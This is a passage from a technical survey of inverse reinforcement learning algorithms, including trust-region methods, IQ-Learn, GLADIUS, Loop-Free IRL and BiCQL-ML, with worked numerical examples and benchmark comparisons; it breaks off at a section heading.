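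The bound can be much larger than the actual gap. If each transition probability in the two-state example is wrong by one percentage point, the error for each pair is 0.02. With soft values of up to 8, the bound is 9 × 8 × 0.02 = 1.44. This exceeds the 0.82 separating θ = 0 from the true θ, so the bound alone can't rule out the wrong reward. But only differences between soft values matter, and the two states' soft values differ by about 0.92, so the actual gap is at most about 9 × 0.01 × 0.92 = 0.08.

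The bound doesn't address two limitations. First, both L and L̂ refer to a policy planned inside the model, while the expert planned in the real world. If the model is wrong about an option that the expert considered and rejected, the best fit may not be the true reward, however small the gap. Second, the fitted policy depends only on the sum r + U. A flexible enough reward could cancel the penalty by adding reward to the actions that the model predicts least accurately, so the penalty works as intended only if the reward formula is too rigid to do this.

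Zeng and colleagues prove the same 1/√K rate for the reward search as before, plus a term for the error in the soft Q-values. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, every stationary point of L̂ is again a global maximum.

Their experiments used 5,000 expert demonstrations per task and separate transition data of varying quality from D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot behaviour. On half-cheetah, the expert scored 12,175 and behavioural cloning scored 4,472. The method scored 7,641 with data from a mediocre controller and 11,231 when the data also included expert behaviour. This improvement fits the bound, because the better data covered more of what the expert did. On Hopper with the mediocre data, however, the method scored 2,453, below cloning's 2,801.

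### Trust regions

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, object that a single-loop reward step can lower the likelihood. They look for steps that can't, using an approximation that holds the old policy fixed:

ℓ_old(θ) = (expert's return under θ) − (old policy's return plus entropy under θ)

If the old policy is soft-optimal for the old θ, then ℓ_old equals L there and has the same slope. Elsewhere ℓ_old is at least as high as L, because the old policy may not be the best one for the new reward. Chen and colleagues prove that ℓ_old exceeds L by at most Cε, where ε is the largest change in any reward and C is a constant. So ℓ_old(θ) − Cε is a lower bound on the likelihood and equals it at the old θ, which means any θ that raises the bound also raises the likelihood.

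This guarantee is empty because the exact procedure never changes θ. If no reward changes by more than ε, the expert's return and the old policy's return each change by at most ε/(1 − γ), so ℓ_old can rise by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ = 0.9. But C is at least 2|A|/(1 − γ)², which is 400 for the same γ with two actions, and its other terms raise it above 100,000 if rewards can be as large as 1. The penalty therefore always outweighs the gain, and the bound is highest at the old θ. Chen and colleagues note that C is often too large and that the search can get stuck when the bound peaks at the old θ, but they present this as an occasional problem, although it always happens with their constant.

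Short steps along the exact gradient would give steady improvement without this machinery if the gradient changes smoothly. In the two-state example, any step size below about 0.35 is short enough.

The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with an adjustable weight. The weight goes up after a round in which the reward changed more than a target amount and down after one in which it changed much less. This weight no longer guarantees improvement, but it limits how much the reward can change before the policy adapts. PIRO also takes several policy and reward steps per round.

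Chen and colleagues compared PIRO with 12 other methods on nine simulated tasks, using one expert trajectory per task (ten for a task in which a robotic hand turns a pen). On Ant, PIRO scored 5,967, compared with 5,383 for the single loop of Zeng and colleagues and 5,926 for the expert. On the largest of three mazes, it scored 8.8, while no other method exceeded 3.4 and the expert scored 11.5. On Hopper, GAIL scored 3,536 and PIRO 3,362. On Humanoid, PIRO scored 5,955 and the expert 5,501. Outscoring the expert is a good result for control, but it means the learner isn't behaving quite like the expert, so return is an imperfect measure of how well the reward explains the expert's recorded behavior.

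*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) deals with the lag by correcting the reward until it fits the new policy, rather than updating the policy until it fits the new reward.

Suppose that policy π_i is soft-optimal for reward r_i, and that the algorithm proposes a new reward r̃ = r_i + αd, where d is a direction of change. It then looks for the best policy for r̃ within a *trust region*, which is a limit on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_i. The limit acts like a charge of η per unit of divergence, with a higher η for a tighter limit. At each step, the new policy π therefore collects

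r̃ + H(π) − η KL(π ‖ π_i)

The divergence is the average of log π − log π_i, so this equals the average of r̃ + η log π_i, plus (1 + η) times the entropy. Dividing everything by 1 + η shows that the new policy is soft-optimal for the reward (r̃ + η log π_i)/(1 + η). Since log π_i and r_i have the same soft-optimal policy, they differ only by shaping, and we can replace one with the other without changing the behaviour:

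(r_i + αd + ηr_i)/(1 + η) = r_i + αd/(1 + η)

The new policy is thus exactly soft-optimal for a reward that has moved a shorter distance in the same direction. The algorithm adopts this corrected reward and discards r̃. For example, if the proposal raises θ by 0.5 and η is 4, the corrected increase is 0.1. The first round starts from a reward of zero and a uniform policy, which already match.

The direction d points from the current reward towards a multiple of the log ratio between the expert's and the learner's visits to each state-action pair. A classifier estimates this ratio, as in adversarial training. The objective is to bring the learner's visits close to the expert's while keeping entropy high. This objective has the same solution as maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning when matching the expert's visits has overriding weight, although it isn't the likelihood.

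Diwan and colleagues prove steady improvement on this objective when the ratio and the trust-region policy are exact. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't carry over perfectly to neural networks. Their best-performing version also departs from the theory by enforcing the limit separately in every state and using the largest η in each batch of data.

Tests of the method covered five MuJoCo tasks and three tasks with simulated commercial robots, with 20 runs per task. Most tasks used 30 expert trajectories, while the two humanoid-robot tasks used motion capture of people walking and running. Averaged over the middle half of runs by score, the method scored 2.4 times as high as earlier ones. Versions without the reward correction did poorly, and so did GAIL with the same kind of policy update, which suggests that the correction accounts for much of the gain.

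In a further test, they froze the learned reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch, first in the original environment and then in an altered one. The scores are normalised returns.

| Task | Method | Original training | New agent | New agent, altered environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point maze | Trust region | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Point maze | Adversarial | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
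| Ant | Trust region | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Ant | Adversarial | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Half-cheetah | Trust region | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 (wind), 0.30 (Mars gravity) |
| Half-cheetah | Adversarial | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 (wind), −0.10 (Mars gravity) |
| Hopper | Trust region | 0.49 | 0.36 | not tested |
| Hopper | Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.12 | not tested |

On Hopper, the adversarial method did better in training, but its reward was much less useful for training a new agent. Retraining with the trust-region rewards also lowered performance, by almost a third on Ant.

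### Signs of failure during training

Outside such experiments the true reward is unknown, so the analyst can't check the learner's return. The log-likelihood estimated from the current policy is a natural substitute, but it is ℓ_old again, which is too high whenever the policy lags.

If the policy in the two-state example stays at its solution for θ = 0 while θ rises, the estimated log-likelihood is −6.30 + 2.80θ, which increases without limit. At θ = 1 the estimate is −3.50, but the actual log-likelihood is −5.95, down from its peak of −5.48 at θ = 0.562. With a finite set of actions, a log-likelihood can't be positive, so a positive estimate proves that the policy is lagging, but here the estimate doesn't become positive until θ passes 2.25. A quicker test is to hold the reward fixed for a while and keep training the policy. If the estimate falls, the policy was lagging and the reward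 steps were too large.

The gradient can also be near zero when the reward is wrong. Suppose θ has overshot to 1, but the lagging policy happens to take a with the expert's probabilities, 0.8 and 0.5. The expert's and the policy's totals then match, so the reward stops changing and training appears to have converged. But the soft-optimal policy for θ = 1 takes a with probability 0.91 in state 1, so further policy training would reveal the mismatch.

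To test for both problems, one can train a new agent on the frozen reward, because the new agent has no history of following the reward as it changed. This requires a full run of reinforcement learning and should use several random starting points. When Diwan and colleagues did this with the adversarial rewards, only a fraction of the runs reached any meaningful performance.

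## Fitting the soft values first and reading off the reward

The alternating methods search over rewards, so each change of reward calls for at least a partial solution of a reinforcement-learning problem. Going from soft values to a reward is much easier. The soft Bellman equation rearranges to

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

where V is the log-sum-exp of Q. This formula is the *inverse soft Bellman operator*. The analyst can put any table of numbers in place of Q and get a reward for which those numbers are the soft Q-values.

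An analyst can therefore fit Q to the expert's choices by supervised learning and compute the reward once, at the end. But the choices determine only Q − V, so the level of Q in each state must come from another source. The methods below differ mainly in which source they use.

### Inverting the choice probabilities

The economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published the first method of this kind in 1993. Taking logarithms of the softmax at λ = 1 gives

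Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)

so the observed frequencies directly give the differences between soft Q-values in a state. In state 1 of the example, frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2 give a difference of 1.39. The level comes from an anchor action b. When its known reward is 0, V(s) is the discounted sum of −log π(b | s) along a path on which the expert always takes b.

In a large problem, the analyst can estimate this sum by simulation. Kang warns that the simulated actions must be anchor actions, because an analyst who drew them from the expert's policy would be solving a different equation.

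The calculation magnifies errors in the frequencies. If the estimated probability of b in state 2 is 0.45 instead of 0.5, the estimate of V(2) rises from 6.93 to 7.99, and the estimated reward for a in that state rises from −0.82 to −0.53. Simulation also needs a model of the transitions, which is hard to estimate when there are many state variables. If its error shrinks as N^(−1/d), for example, where N is the number of records and d the number of variables, halving the error with ten variables takes 1,024 times as much data. Hotz and Miller's method therefore has trouble with many variables because it needs so much data, while the difficulty for Rust's nested method is the computation.

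### Searching over Q alone

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, started from min-max inverse reinforcement learning and replaced the reward with Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]. The best policy for that reward is simply the softmax of Q, so the inner search disappears. What remains is to maximise one function of Q:

J(Q) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ (Q(s_t, a_t) − γ E[V(s′)])] − V(s₀) − (penalty on the implied reward)

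They prove that J is concave in Q, so it has no false peaks if Q is a free table of numbers.

Without the penalty, J is the expert's return under the implied reward minus the soft value of the starting state. The same cancellation of soft values that simplified the likelihood, run in reverse, turns this into

E_expert[Σ γᵗ (Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t))]

which is the discounted log-likelihood of the softmax of Q. Behavioural cloning maximises the same thing. Shaping leaves this part of J unchanged, so only the penalty chooses among rewards that fit equally well. The penalty is also the only part of J that depends on the transitions, so in principle any advantage over cloning has to come from it.

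A very small penalty on the squared reward works much like the least-squares rule of Belomestny and colleagues, except that the penalty weights state-action pairs by the expert's discounted visits. In the two-state example, for an expert who starts in state 1, the reward chosen with this penalty reproduces the expert's probabilities. But after the swap in state 1, it predicts that the expert will take action a there with probability 0.65, when the true probability is 0.49.

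A larger penalty also makes the fitted policy more random than the expert. Garg and colleagues show that penalising αr² is equivalent to finding the policy that minimises 1/(4α) times the chi-squared distance between its visits and the expert's, minus its entropy. As α grows, the distance counts for less relative to the entropy. Other penalties correspond to other distances. Capping the size of the reward, for example, gives the total variation distance.

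None of this matters much for imitation in the same environment. Garg and colleagues needed fewer than 15 lines of code to turn a standard soft Q-learning program into theirs. On Atari games, they report scores three to seven times those of earlier methods, with a third as much interaction with the environment. They also found that the learned and true rewards were highly correlated, but this doesn't establish that the shaping is right.

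### Starting from a clone

Since the likelihood part of IQ-Learn is cloning, it makes sense to start with a clone. In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023), Watson, Huang and Heess clone the expert's policy π and then use λ log(π(a | s)/μ(a | s)) as a reward for further training, where μ is a fixed reference policy. If μ is uniform, this is λ log π plus a constant, so the clone is already soft-optimal for it. The reward is positive for actions the expert takes more often than the reference policy does, and zero where the clone matches the reference. Further training can therefore teach an agent to return to situations the expert demonstrated, which a clone alone doesn't learn.

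Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the log-probabilities are also enough to compare policies. Shaping changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference between two returns. In the two-state example, always choosing action *a* earns 5.62 from state 1 under the true reward, and the expert's policy earns 2.37. Under log π the returns are −2.23 and −5.48, so the difference is 3.25 in both cases. This works only while the transitions stay the same, so we can't use it to answer the question about the swap.

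To recover a particular reward, van der Laan and colleagues assume that the average reward under some reference policy ν is known in every state. An anchor is the special case where ν always takes the same action. If the known average is 0, the procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate π(a | s) by classification, which means predicting the action from the state.
2. Find the ordinary Q-values q of the policy ν when the reward is log π. They satisfy q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + γ E[Σ ν(a′ | s′) q(s′, a′)].
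3. Set r(s, a) = q(s, a) − Σ ν(a′ | s) q(s, a′).

With b as the anchor in the two-state example, q in state 1 is −7.29 for a and −7.85 for b. The difference is the true reward, 0.56. The second step only evaluates a fixed policy, so it needs no log-sum-exp and no search for a better policy. An analyst can do it by repeated regression, each time predicting log π plus the discounted current estimate at the next state. In a 2025 paper, the same three researchers described this kind of method as "just classification and a few regressions". Their 2026 paper adds confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as the return of an untried policy.

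Repeated regression can fail when the data come from a different policy than the one under evaluation. In an example from Kang, state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The discount is 0.99, and the regression can only represent values of the form θ in state 1 and 2θ in state 2. Suppose 99% of the data come from state 1 and the current θ is 1. The target in both states is then 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, and the best fit is θ = 1.94. Each further regression nearly doubles θ. Kang uses the example against temporal-difference learning, which adjusts θ a little after each transition, but full regressions diverge here too. They would converge to 0 if the regression could set the two values separately.

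### The cost of squaring a sampled error

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, wanted a single objective that gradient descent could minimise without a model of the transitions. Their method, GLADIUS, adds two losses. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the softmax of Q, which fixes the differences within each state. The second fixes the levels by penalising violations of the soft Bellman equation at the anchor, where the reward is known:

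(r(s, b) + γ E[V(s′)] − Q(s, b))²

If Q equals log π in the two-state example, the first loss is at its minimum, but the violation for b is 1.61 in state 1 and 0.69 in state 2. Both violations disappear only if we raise the Q-values by the true soft values, 7.85 in state 1 and 6.93 in state 2.

The squared error contains an expectation over next states, but a log usually contains only one next state for each recorded action. Using that state in place of the expectation gives the sampled error X = r + γV(s′) − Q. The average of X is the true error, but the average of X² exceeds the true squared error by the variance of X, which is γ² times the variance of V(s′). Rawat and Rust describe the same excess, called the *double-sampling* bias, in ordinary reinforcement learning. Two independent next states for each action would remove it, because the product of their errors averages to the true squared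 error.

In a small example, γ = 0.9 and an anchor with a reward of 0 leads to one of two states with equal probability. Their true soft values are 10 and 6, so the correct Q is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The sampled error is either 9 − 7.2 = 1.8 or 5.4 − 7.2 = −1.8, so the squared error is always 3.24, even though Q is exactly right. For comparison, a wrong candidate puts the two soft values at 9 and 7 and Q at 8.2.

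| Candidate | True squared error | Average squared error with one next state | After GLADIUS's correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct (10 and 6, Q = 7.2) | 0 | 3.24 | 0 |
| Wrong (9 and 7, Q = 8.2) | 1 | 1.81 | 1 |

The uncorrected loss favours the wrong candidate because its next states look more alike, and more data wouldn't change this.

GLADIUS estimates the variance and subtracts it. A second function, ζ(s, a), learns to predict V(s′) by least squares. Its best prediction is E[V(s′)], and its average squared error is then the variance. The corrected loss for the anchor is

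(r + γV(s′) − Q)² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ)²

For the correct candidate, ζ = 8 and the correction is 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, which leaves 0. If ζ is wrong, its squared error is too large and the formula subtracts too much. The algorithm therefore alternates between a gradient step on ζ to maximize the corrected loss and one on Q to minimize it. At the end, ζ also supplies the expectation needed to compute the reward of every recorded action, r = Q − γζ. If transitions are deterministic, as when a language model adds a token to a text, the variance is zero and ζ is unnecessary.

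### What the convergence result assumes

Kang and colleagues prove that GLADIUS approaches the true soft Q-values in the states the expert visits. The error from limited data shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. The error from stopping early shrinks at best as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of gradient steps. At that rate, halving this error takes 16 times as many steps.

The result needs a soft-optimal expert and a correct anchor reward in every state. It also needs *realisability*, which means that the chosen class of functions contains the true Q. The remaining condition concerns the shape of the loss. The *Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality* requires, for some constant c > 0,

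½ |∇g|² ≥ c (g − g_min)

Wherever the loss g is above its minimum, the inequality requires a nonzero slope, and the required steepness increases with g. A search that follows the slope downhill therefore can't get stuck at a false minimum. A function can satisfy the inequality without being convex, as x² + 3 sin² x does.

Kang and colleagues derive the inequality by assuming that small changes to the weights of the function representing Q can move the Q-value of every action in every recorded state independently of the others. They assume the same of ζ's values at the recorded state-action pairs. A weighted sum of features meets this condition if the features at those points are linearly independent, and very wide smooth neural networks usually meet it too.

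If no state-action pair occurs twice in the log, a ζ that can take any value at each pair can fit every recorded V(s′) exactly. The subtracted term is then zero, so the correction disappears and the full double-sampling bias returns. The guarantee is therefore most credible where pairs recur often, as they do when the state is a bus's mileage, recorded in a few coarse steps.

### Recovering the costs of a simulated bus company

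Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of Rust's bus problem. Mileage runs from 1 to 20, keeping an engine for another period costs an amount equal to its mileage, and replacing it costs 5. Each trajectory covers 100 periods. They reported the average percentage error in the estimated rewards for the simulated manager's choices.

| Trajectories | Rust's nested method | ML-IRL | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
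| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 | ran out of memory | 119 | 46 |

ML-IRL is the offline method of Zeng and colleagues, and SAmQ groups similar states before solving for their values. GLADIUS surprisingly did better than the first two methods, even though they had the true transition probabilities and the correct cost formula. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the data, which mostly cover low mileages, where a neural network fits closely.

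The anchor probably explains part of it as well. Kang's lecture note gives replacement as the anchor in the bus problem, so GLADIUS started with the replacement cost, while the nested method and ML-IRL had to estimate it. With 1,000 trajectories, their estimates were 5.03 and 5.04. Replacements made up about 43% of the choices in the test data. IQ-Learn and cloning don't use an anchor, so they could not find the particular reward used as the correct answer in the test, and their errors of around 100% mostly measure shaping.

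In a second test, Kang and colleagues added irrelevant state variables. With 1,000 trajectories, the error of GLADIUS rose from 1.24% with two such variables to 6.07% with 20 and 11.35% with 100. SAmQ had an error of 2.77% with five variables and could not run with 20. These are good results for a problem with about 10¹³⁰ possible states, but the convergence theorem doesn't cover them. The network had two layers of ten units, or roughly 1,200 weights if each variable enters as one number. The training data contained about 80,000 states with two actions each, and that is too few weights to adjust all 160,000 Q-values independently.

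### Continuous actions and diffusion policies

A robot arm has no finite list of actions whose frequencies an analyst could count. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, use slopes instead. For a soft-optimal expert, λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and V doesn't depend on the action, so

λ ∇ₐ log π(a | s) = ∇ₐ Q(s, a)

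where ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action. This is the continuous counterpart of Hotz and Miller's inversion. Suppose Q(s, a) = −(a − 2)²/2 and λ = 1. The expert's actions then follow a normal distribution around 2 with a standard deviation of 1. At a = 3, both slopes are −1.

The slope of log π is the *score*, and a *diffusion policy* provides an estimate of it. Such a policy generates actions by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step, and the direction of each step depends on the score. Once a diffusion policy has learned from the demonstrations, Loop-Free IRL has three stages:

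1. Train a network for Q so that its slopes match the scores. Then train a network for V on actions from a reference policy, by minimising the average of exp(z) − z − 1, where z = (Q − V)/λ. The minimum is where exp(z) averages 1, which makes V the log-sum-exp of Q without any need to compute an integral.
2. Learn an offset b(s) to add to Q and V, because slopes can't determine the level in each state. The offset should make Q zero at *absorbing states*, where the task has ended and no more reward is possible. Elsewhere it should keep the squared implied reward small.
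3. Train a reward network to predict Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

Each stage runs once, using the finished results of the stage before. The second stage adds real information at the absorbing states. In all other states it chooses the smallest reward, as IQ-Learn's penalty does. It also squares an error that contains one sampled next state, without a correction like GLADIUS's, so when transitions are random, it will favour offsets that give the possible next states similar values.

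The first stage departs from the model of the expert in two ways. To sharpen Q, Chen and colleagues require each recorded action to have a Q-value higher than its neighbours' by a fixed margin. But a soft-optimal expert often takes actions that aren't the best nearby. In the example above, the expert sometimes chooses 3, although 2.9 is better.

The other departure is that they match slopes at every noise level. A diffusion model learns the score of the expert's actions after noise is added, which is close to the expert's own score only when there is little noise. Halfway through the process, the noisy actions in the example might be centred on 1, so the score would point towards 1 instead of 2.

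Despite these approximations, the method did well on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robotic hand that turns a pen, and a robot task that involves pushing a T-shaped block. Chen and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the true ones on the same state-action pairs. The table lists the average correlations over the six tasks and the running times on two. ML-IRL here is the single-loop method of Zeng and colleagues, and DIFO and DRAIL are adversarial methods that use diffusion models as classifiers.

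| Method | Correlation | Rank correlation | Hours, smallest maze | Hours, kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loop-Free IRL | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 1.87 |
| ML-IRL | 0.69 | 0.72 | 9.76 | 18.42 |
| DIFO | 0.68 | 0.76 | 2.47 | 7.40 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.66 | 0.74 | 1.38 | 9.55 |
| DRAIL | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.70 | 3.33 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 | 6.88 | 13.72 |

Loop-Free IRL had the highest correlation on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, block pushing, DIFO reached 0.83 and Loop-Free IRL reached 0.72. Chen and colleagues also trained new agents on the learned rewards in the mazes and the kitchen. The agents trained on Loop-Free IRL's rewards were the best or close to the best in most settings. Leaving out the offset made the results worse on all the tasks they checked, as did halving the number of demonstrations.

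Chen and colleagues report that their method is two to three times as fast as the fastest alternative. Their running times, which include training the diffusion policy, give ratios from 1.7 on the largest maze to 3.2 on the smallest. The method is 7 to 23 times as fast as the single loop. But it produces only a reward, so getting a policy still requires training an agent on that reward, while the single loop ends with a trained policy.

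### When to fit the soft values first

This approach is most attractive when nobody can try out new policies, the expert has only a few actions, and the analyst knows the reward of one of them. Studies of physicians or customers often meet the first two conditions. If the analyst doesn't know the reward of any action, the method still returns a reward, but its forecasts for a changed environment depend on an arbitrary choice.

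Imitation in an unchanged environment doesn't usually require recovering the reward. Kang and colleagues compared GLADIUS with cloning on three small control tasks and concluded that cloning is consistently better, but their results are less clear. On a lunar-landing task with one demonstration, GLADIUS reached 107% of the expert's score and cloning 103%, and on a pole-balancing task both always reached 100%. Most of the other results favour cloning, but by less than the variation between episodes.

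Alternating updates are better when the analyst knows something about the reward's form, for example that it is a weighted sum of a few features. That knowledge is hard to impose on Q, because a simple reward can have complicated soft values. If Q is left unconstrained, fitting it by maximum likelihood gets no more from a small log than cloning does. On the simulated robots, with one trajectory per task, cloning failed badly and the single-loop method did well.

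A discount close to 1 also makes the subtraction sensitive to errors in Q that differ between states. In the simulated bus problem, the soft Q-values are around −55 and the rewards are between −1 and −10. If Q is wrong by 1% in one state and right in the next, the error in the reward is about 0.55, which is more than a tenth of the replacement cost. An error that is the same in every state matters little, because the subtraction shrinks it to 1 − γ, or 5%, of its size.

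The recovered reward is least reliable in states that the expert rarely visits. An alternating method that can run its own policy will reach some of these states and lower the reward there if the expert stayed away. Fitting Q to a log can't make this correction. With 50 trajectories, GLADIUS estimated the cost of running a bus at mileage 10 as 13.7, when the true cost was 10. This hardly affected its average error, because the manager almost never let a bus get that far. But if engines became more expensive, the manager would keep them longer, and a forecast based on this reward would predict replacements too early.

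## BiCQL-ML: the method described as soft value matching

Soft value matching takes its name from BiCQL-ML, an algorithm Park introduced in November 2025. BiCQL-ML works from a fixed log and, like the single-loop methods, alternates between two updates. It updates soft Q-values instead of a policy, then applies the inverse soft Bellman operator to those Q-values to get each new reward. In the abstract, Park describes this as maximum likelihood estimation and says that it converges to a reward for which the expert is soft-optimal.

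The "CQL" in the name stands for conservative Q-learning, a method for a different problem, in which the rewards are known. Park borrows a penalty from it, and the likelihood comes in through that penalty.

### Conservative Q-learning

Offline reinforcement learning looks for a good policy using only a log that includes rewards, without trying out any actions. Q-learning is risky in this setting. It moves each Q-value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which depends on the Q-values of all the actions available there, including actions never taken in the log. If one of these Q-values is too high, the learned policy will favour that action, and no new experience will correct the error.

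Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured such overestimation in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A standard precaution is to train two Q-functions and use the lower estimate. On one set of recordings of the simulated hopper, this still overestimated the learned policy's value by 3.7 million, although returns on that task are only a few thousand. On another set, it overestimated the value by 26 trillion.

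Their remedy adds a penalty to the squared error in the Bellman equation. For each recorded action a in state s, the penalty is α times

log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)) − Q(s, a)

where the sum covers all actions a′ and α sets the penalty's weight. Lowering the log-sum-exp pushes down the highest Q-values in the state, while the second term pushes the recorded action's Q-value back up.

With a table of Q-values we can work out the effect exactly. Let π_data(a | s) be how often the log contains action a in state s, let π(a | s) be the softmax of Q, and let y(s, a) be the Bellman target, meaning the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the squared error has a factor of ½, the slope of the loss with respect to Q(s, a), per visit to s, is

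π_data(a | s)(Q(s, a) − y(s, a)) + α(π(a | s) − π_data(a | s))

Setting this to zero gives

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) + α(1 − π(a | s)/π_data(a | s))

Suppose the log contains two actions with frequencies 0.8 and 0.2, the softmax of Q gives each a probability of 0.5, and α = 1. The penalty then raises the common action's Q-value by 0.375 and lowers the rare action's by 1.5. The common action is now overestimated, but the average Q-value under the policy falls by 0.56. The penalty can never raise this average, because the average of π/π_data under π is at least 1. Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimated value of the policy is therefore a lower bound on its true value. With unlimited data, the bound holds for any positive α, but with limited data α must be large enough to outweigh the sampling error.

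The method helped most with logs of mixed quality. On hopper data that combined random and expert behaviour, it scored 110.5 on a scale where the expert scores about 100, while the best of the other methods scored 11.1 and behavioural cloning scored 10.1. On data from the expert alone, it scored 109.9 and cloning scored 109.0. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that a conservative method with multi-step targets consistently beats single-step ones on the D4RL tasks and is less prone to excessive pessimism. BiCQL-ML uses the original single-step penalty.

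### The two updates

Park's log, D, contains states, actions and next states but no rewards. Part of it, D_E, comes from the expert. The algorithm starts with a reward network r_θ and a Q-network, then alternates between two kinds of update:

1. Fit Q to the current reward. On batches from D, reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r_θ(s, a) + γV(s′), plus α times the conservative penalty. V is the log-sum-exp of an older copy of Q, which the algorithm refreshes only occasionally.
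2. Fit the reward to the current Q. On batches from D_E, adjust θ to reduce the squared difference between r_θ(s, a) and Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

Both updates use the observed next state, but neither has the double-sampling bias that GLADIUS had to correct. Each update holds V(s′) fixed while adjusting something else, so the variance of V(s′) only adds a constant to the loss.

It isn't obvious why this counts as maximum likelihood. Park defines the likelihood as the probability of the expert's actions under the softmax of Q, and seeks the reward parameters θ that maximise it. But Park notes that once Q is fixed, this likelihood has zero gradient in θ, because θ no longer appears in it. The second update replaces the likelihood with a regression, which doesn't measure how probable the expert's actions are.

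The first update contains the likelihood. Since log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), its conservative penalty is exactly the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions under the softmax of Q. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) write the behavioural cloning loss in the same form in *SQIL*. The first update therefore trains a behavioural clone, while the squared error keeps the clone's Q-values close to the soft Q-values of the current reward.

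When the current reward is zero, this is almost the same as a method that Piot and colleagues proposed in 2014 and that Reddy and colleagues call regularised behavioural cloning. That method adds a penalty on the size of the implied reward to the cloning loss, so that the Q-values reflect where actions lead. BiCQL-ML in effect repeats this method, but each time it penalises departures from the reward found in the previous round instead of from zero.

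### What one round does to the reward

Park doesn't derive the combined effect of the two updates, but it follows directly from the formula for the penalty. Suppose that Q and the reward are tables, every action occurs in the log in every state, and each update runs until it converges. After the first update,

Q(s, a) = r_old(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] + α(1 − π_new(a | s)/π_data(a | s))

where π_new is the softmax of the new Q. The second update subtracts γ E[V(s′)], which leaves

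r_new(s, a) = r_old(s, a) + α(1 − π_new(a | s)/π_data(a | s))

The reward rises for actions that the log contains more often than the model predicts, and falls for the others. In conservative Q-learning, this term is a deliberate distortion of the Q-values. BiCQL-ML treats the distortion as evidence about the reward. (Park's squared error has no factor of ½, which has the same effect as halving α.)

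In this example, an expert has a single state and two actions, which it takes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. We set α = 1 and γ = 0, so the future doesn't matter. The procedure starts from a reward of zero and gives the following results.

| Rounds | Probability of the first action | Reward, first action | Reward, second action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.15 | −0.60 |
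| 2 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.87 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.25 | −0.99 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 0.28 | −1.11 |

A single round is regularised cloning, and it makes the expert look more random than it is. Further rounds correct this because the squared error no longer shrinks the reward towards zero. Near the limit, each round divides the remaining error in the log-odds by 1 + α, which is 2 here.

In the exact version of BiCQL-ML, the penalty weight α therefore works as a step size. It changes how many rounds the procedure needs but not the policy it ends with. In conservative Q-learning, α does affect the result and can be hard to choose. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted α automatically, one setting drove it into the millions and the Q-values down to about −1 million, while a looser setting failed to stop the Q-values from exploding on some data from human operators.

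In the exact version of the method, the final policy reproduces the action frequencies in the log, so it is identical to a cloned policy. If BiCQL-ML does better than cloning, the improvement must come from something not in the exact version, such as a restricted reward, stopping early, or training a new agent on the learned reward.

We can also use the update formula to identify which of the many equivalent rewards the procedure finds. If we weight each action by its frequency in the log, the average change in reward in a state is α(1 − 1) = 0, so the weighted average reward in each state stays at its starting value. In the table above, for example, 0.8 × 0.28 − 0.2 × 1.11 is zero up to rounding.

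In the two-state example, starting from zero gives rewards of 0.325 for a and −1.299 for b in state 1, and 0.119 and −0.119 in state 2. These rewards reproduce the expert's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. But after the swap in state 1, they predict that the expert takes a there with probability 0.85, while the true probability is 0.49. The reward log π, which contains no more information than a clone, is slightly closer, predicting 0.80.

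This is the normalisation of van der Laan and colleagues, with the expert's own policy as the reference policy and an average reward of zero. They require the analyst to know this average. In BiCQL-ML, it results from where the search starts, and Park initialises the reward network with random weights.

### The contraction argument

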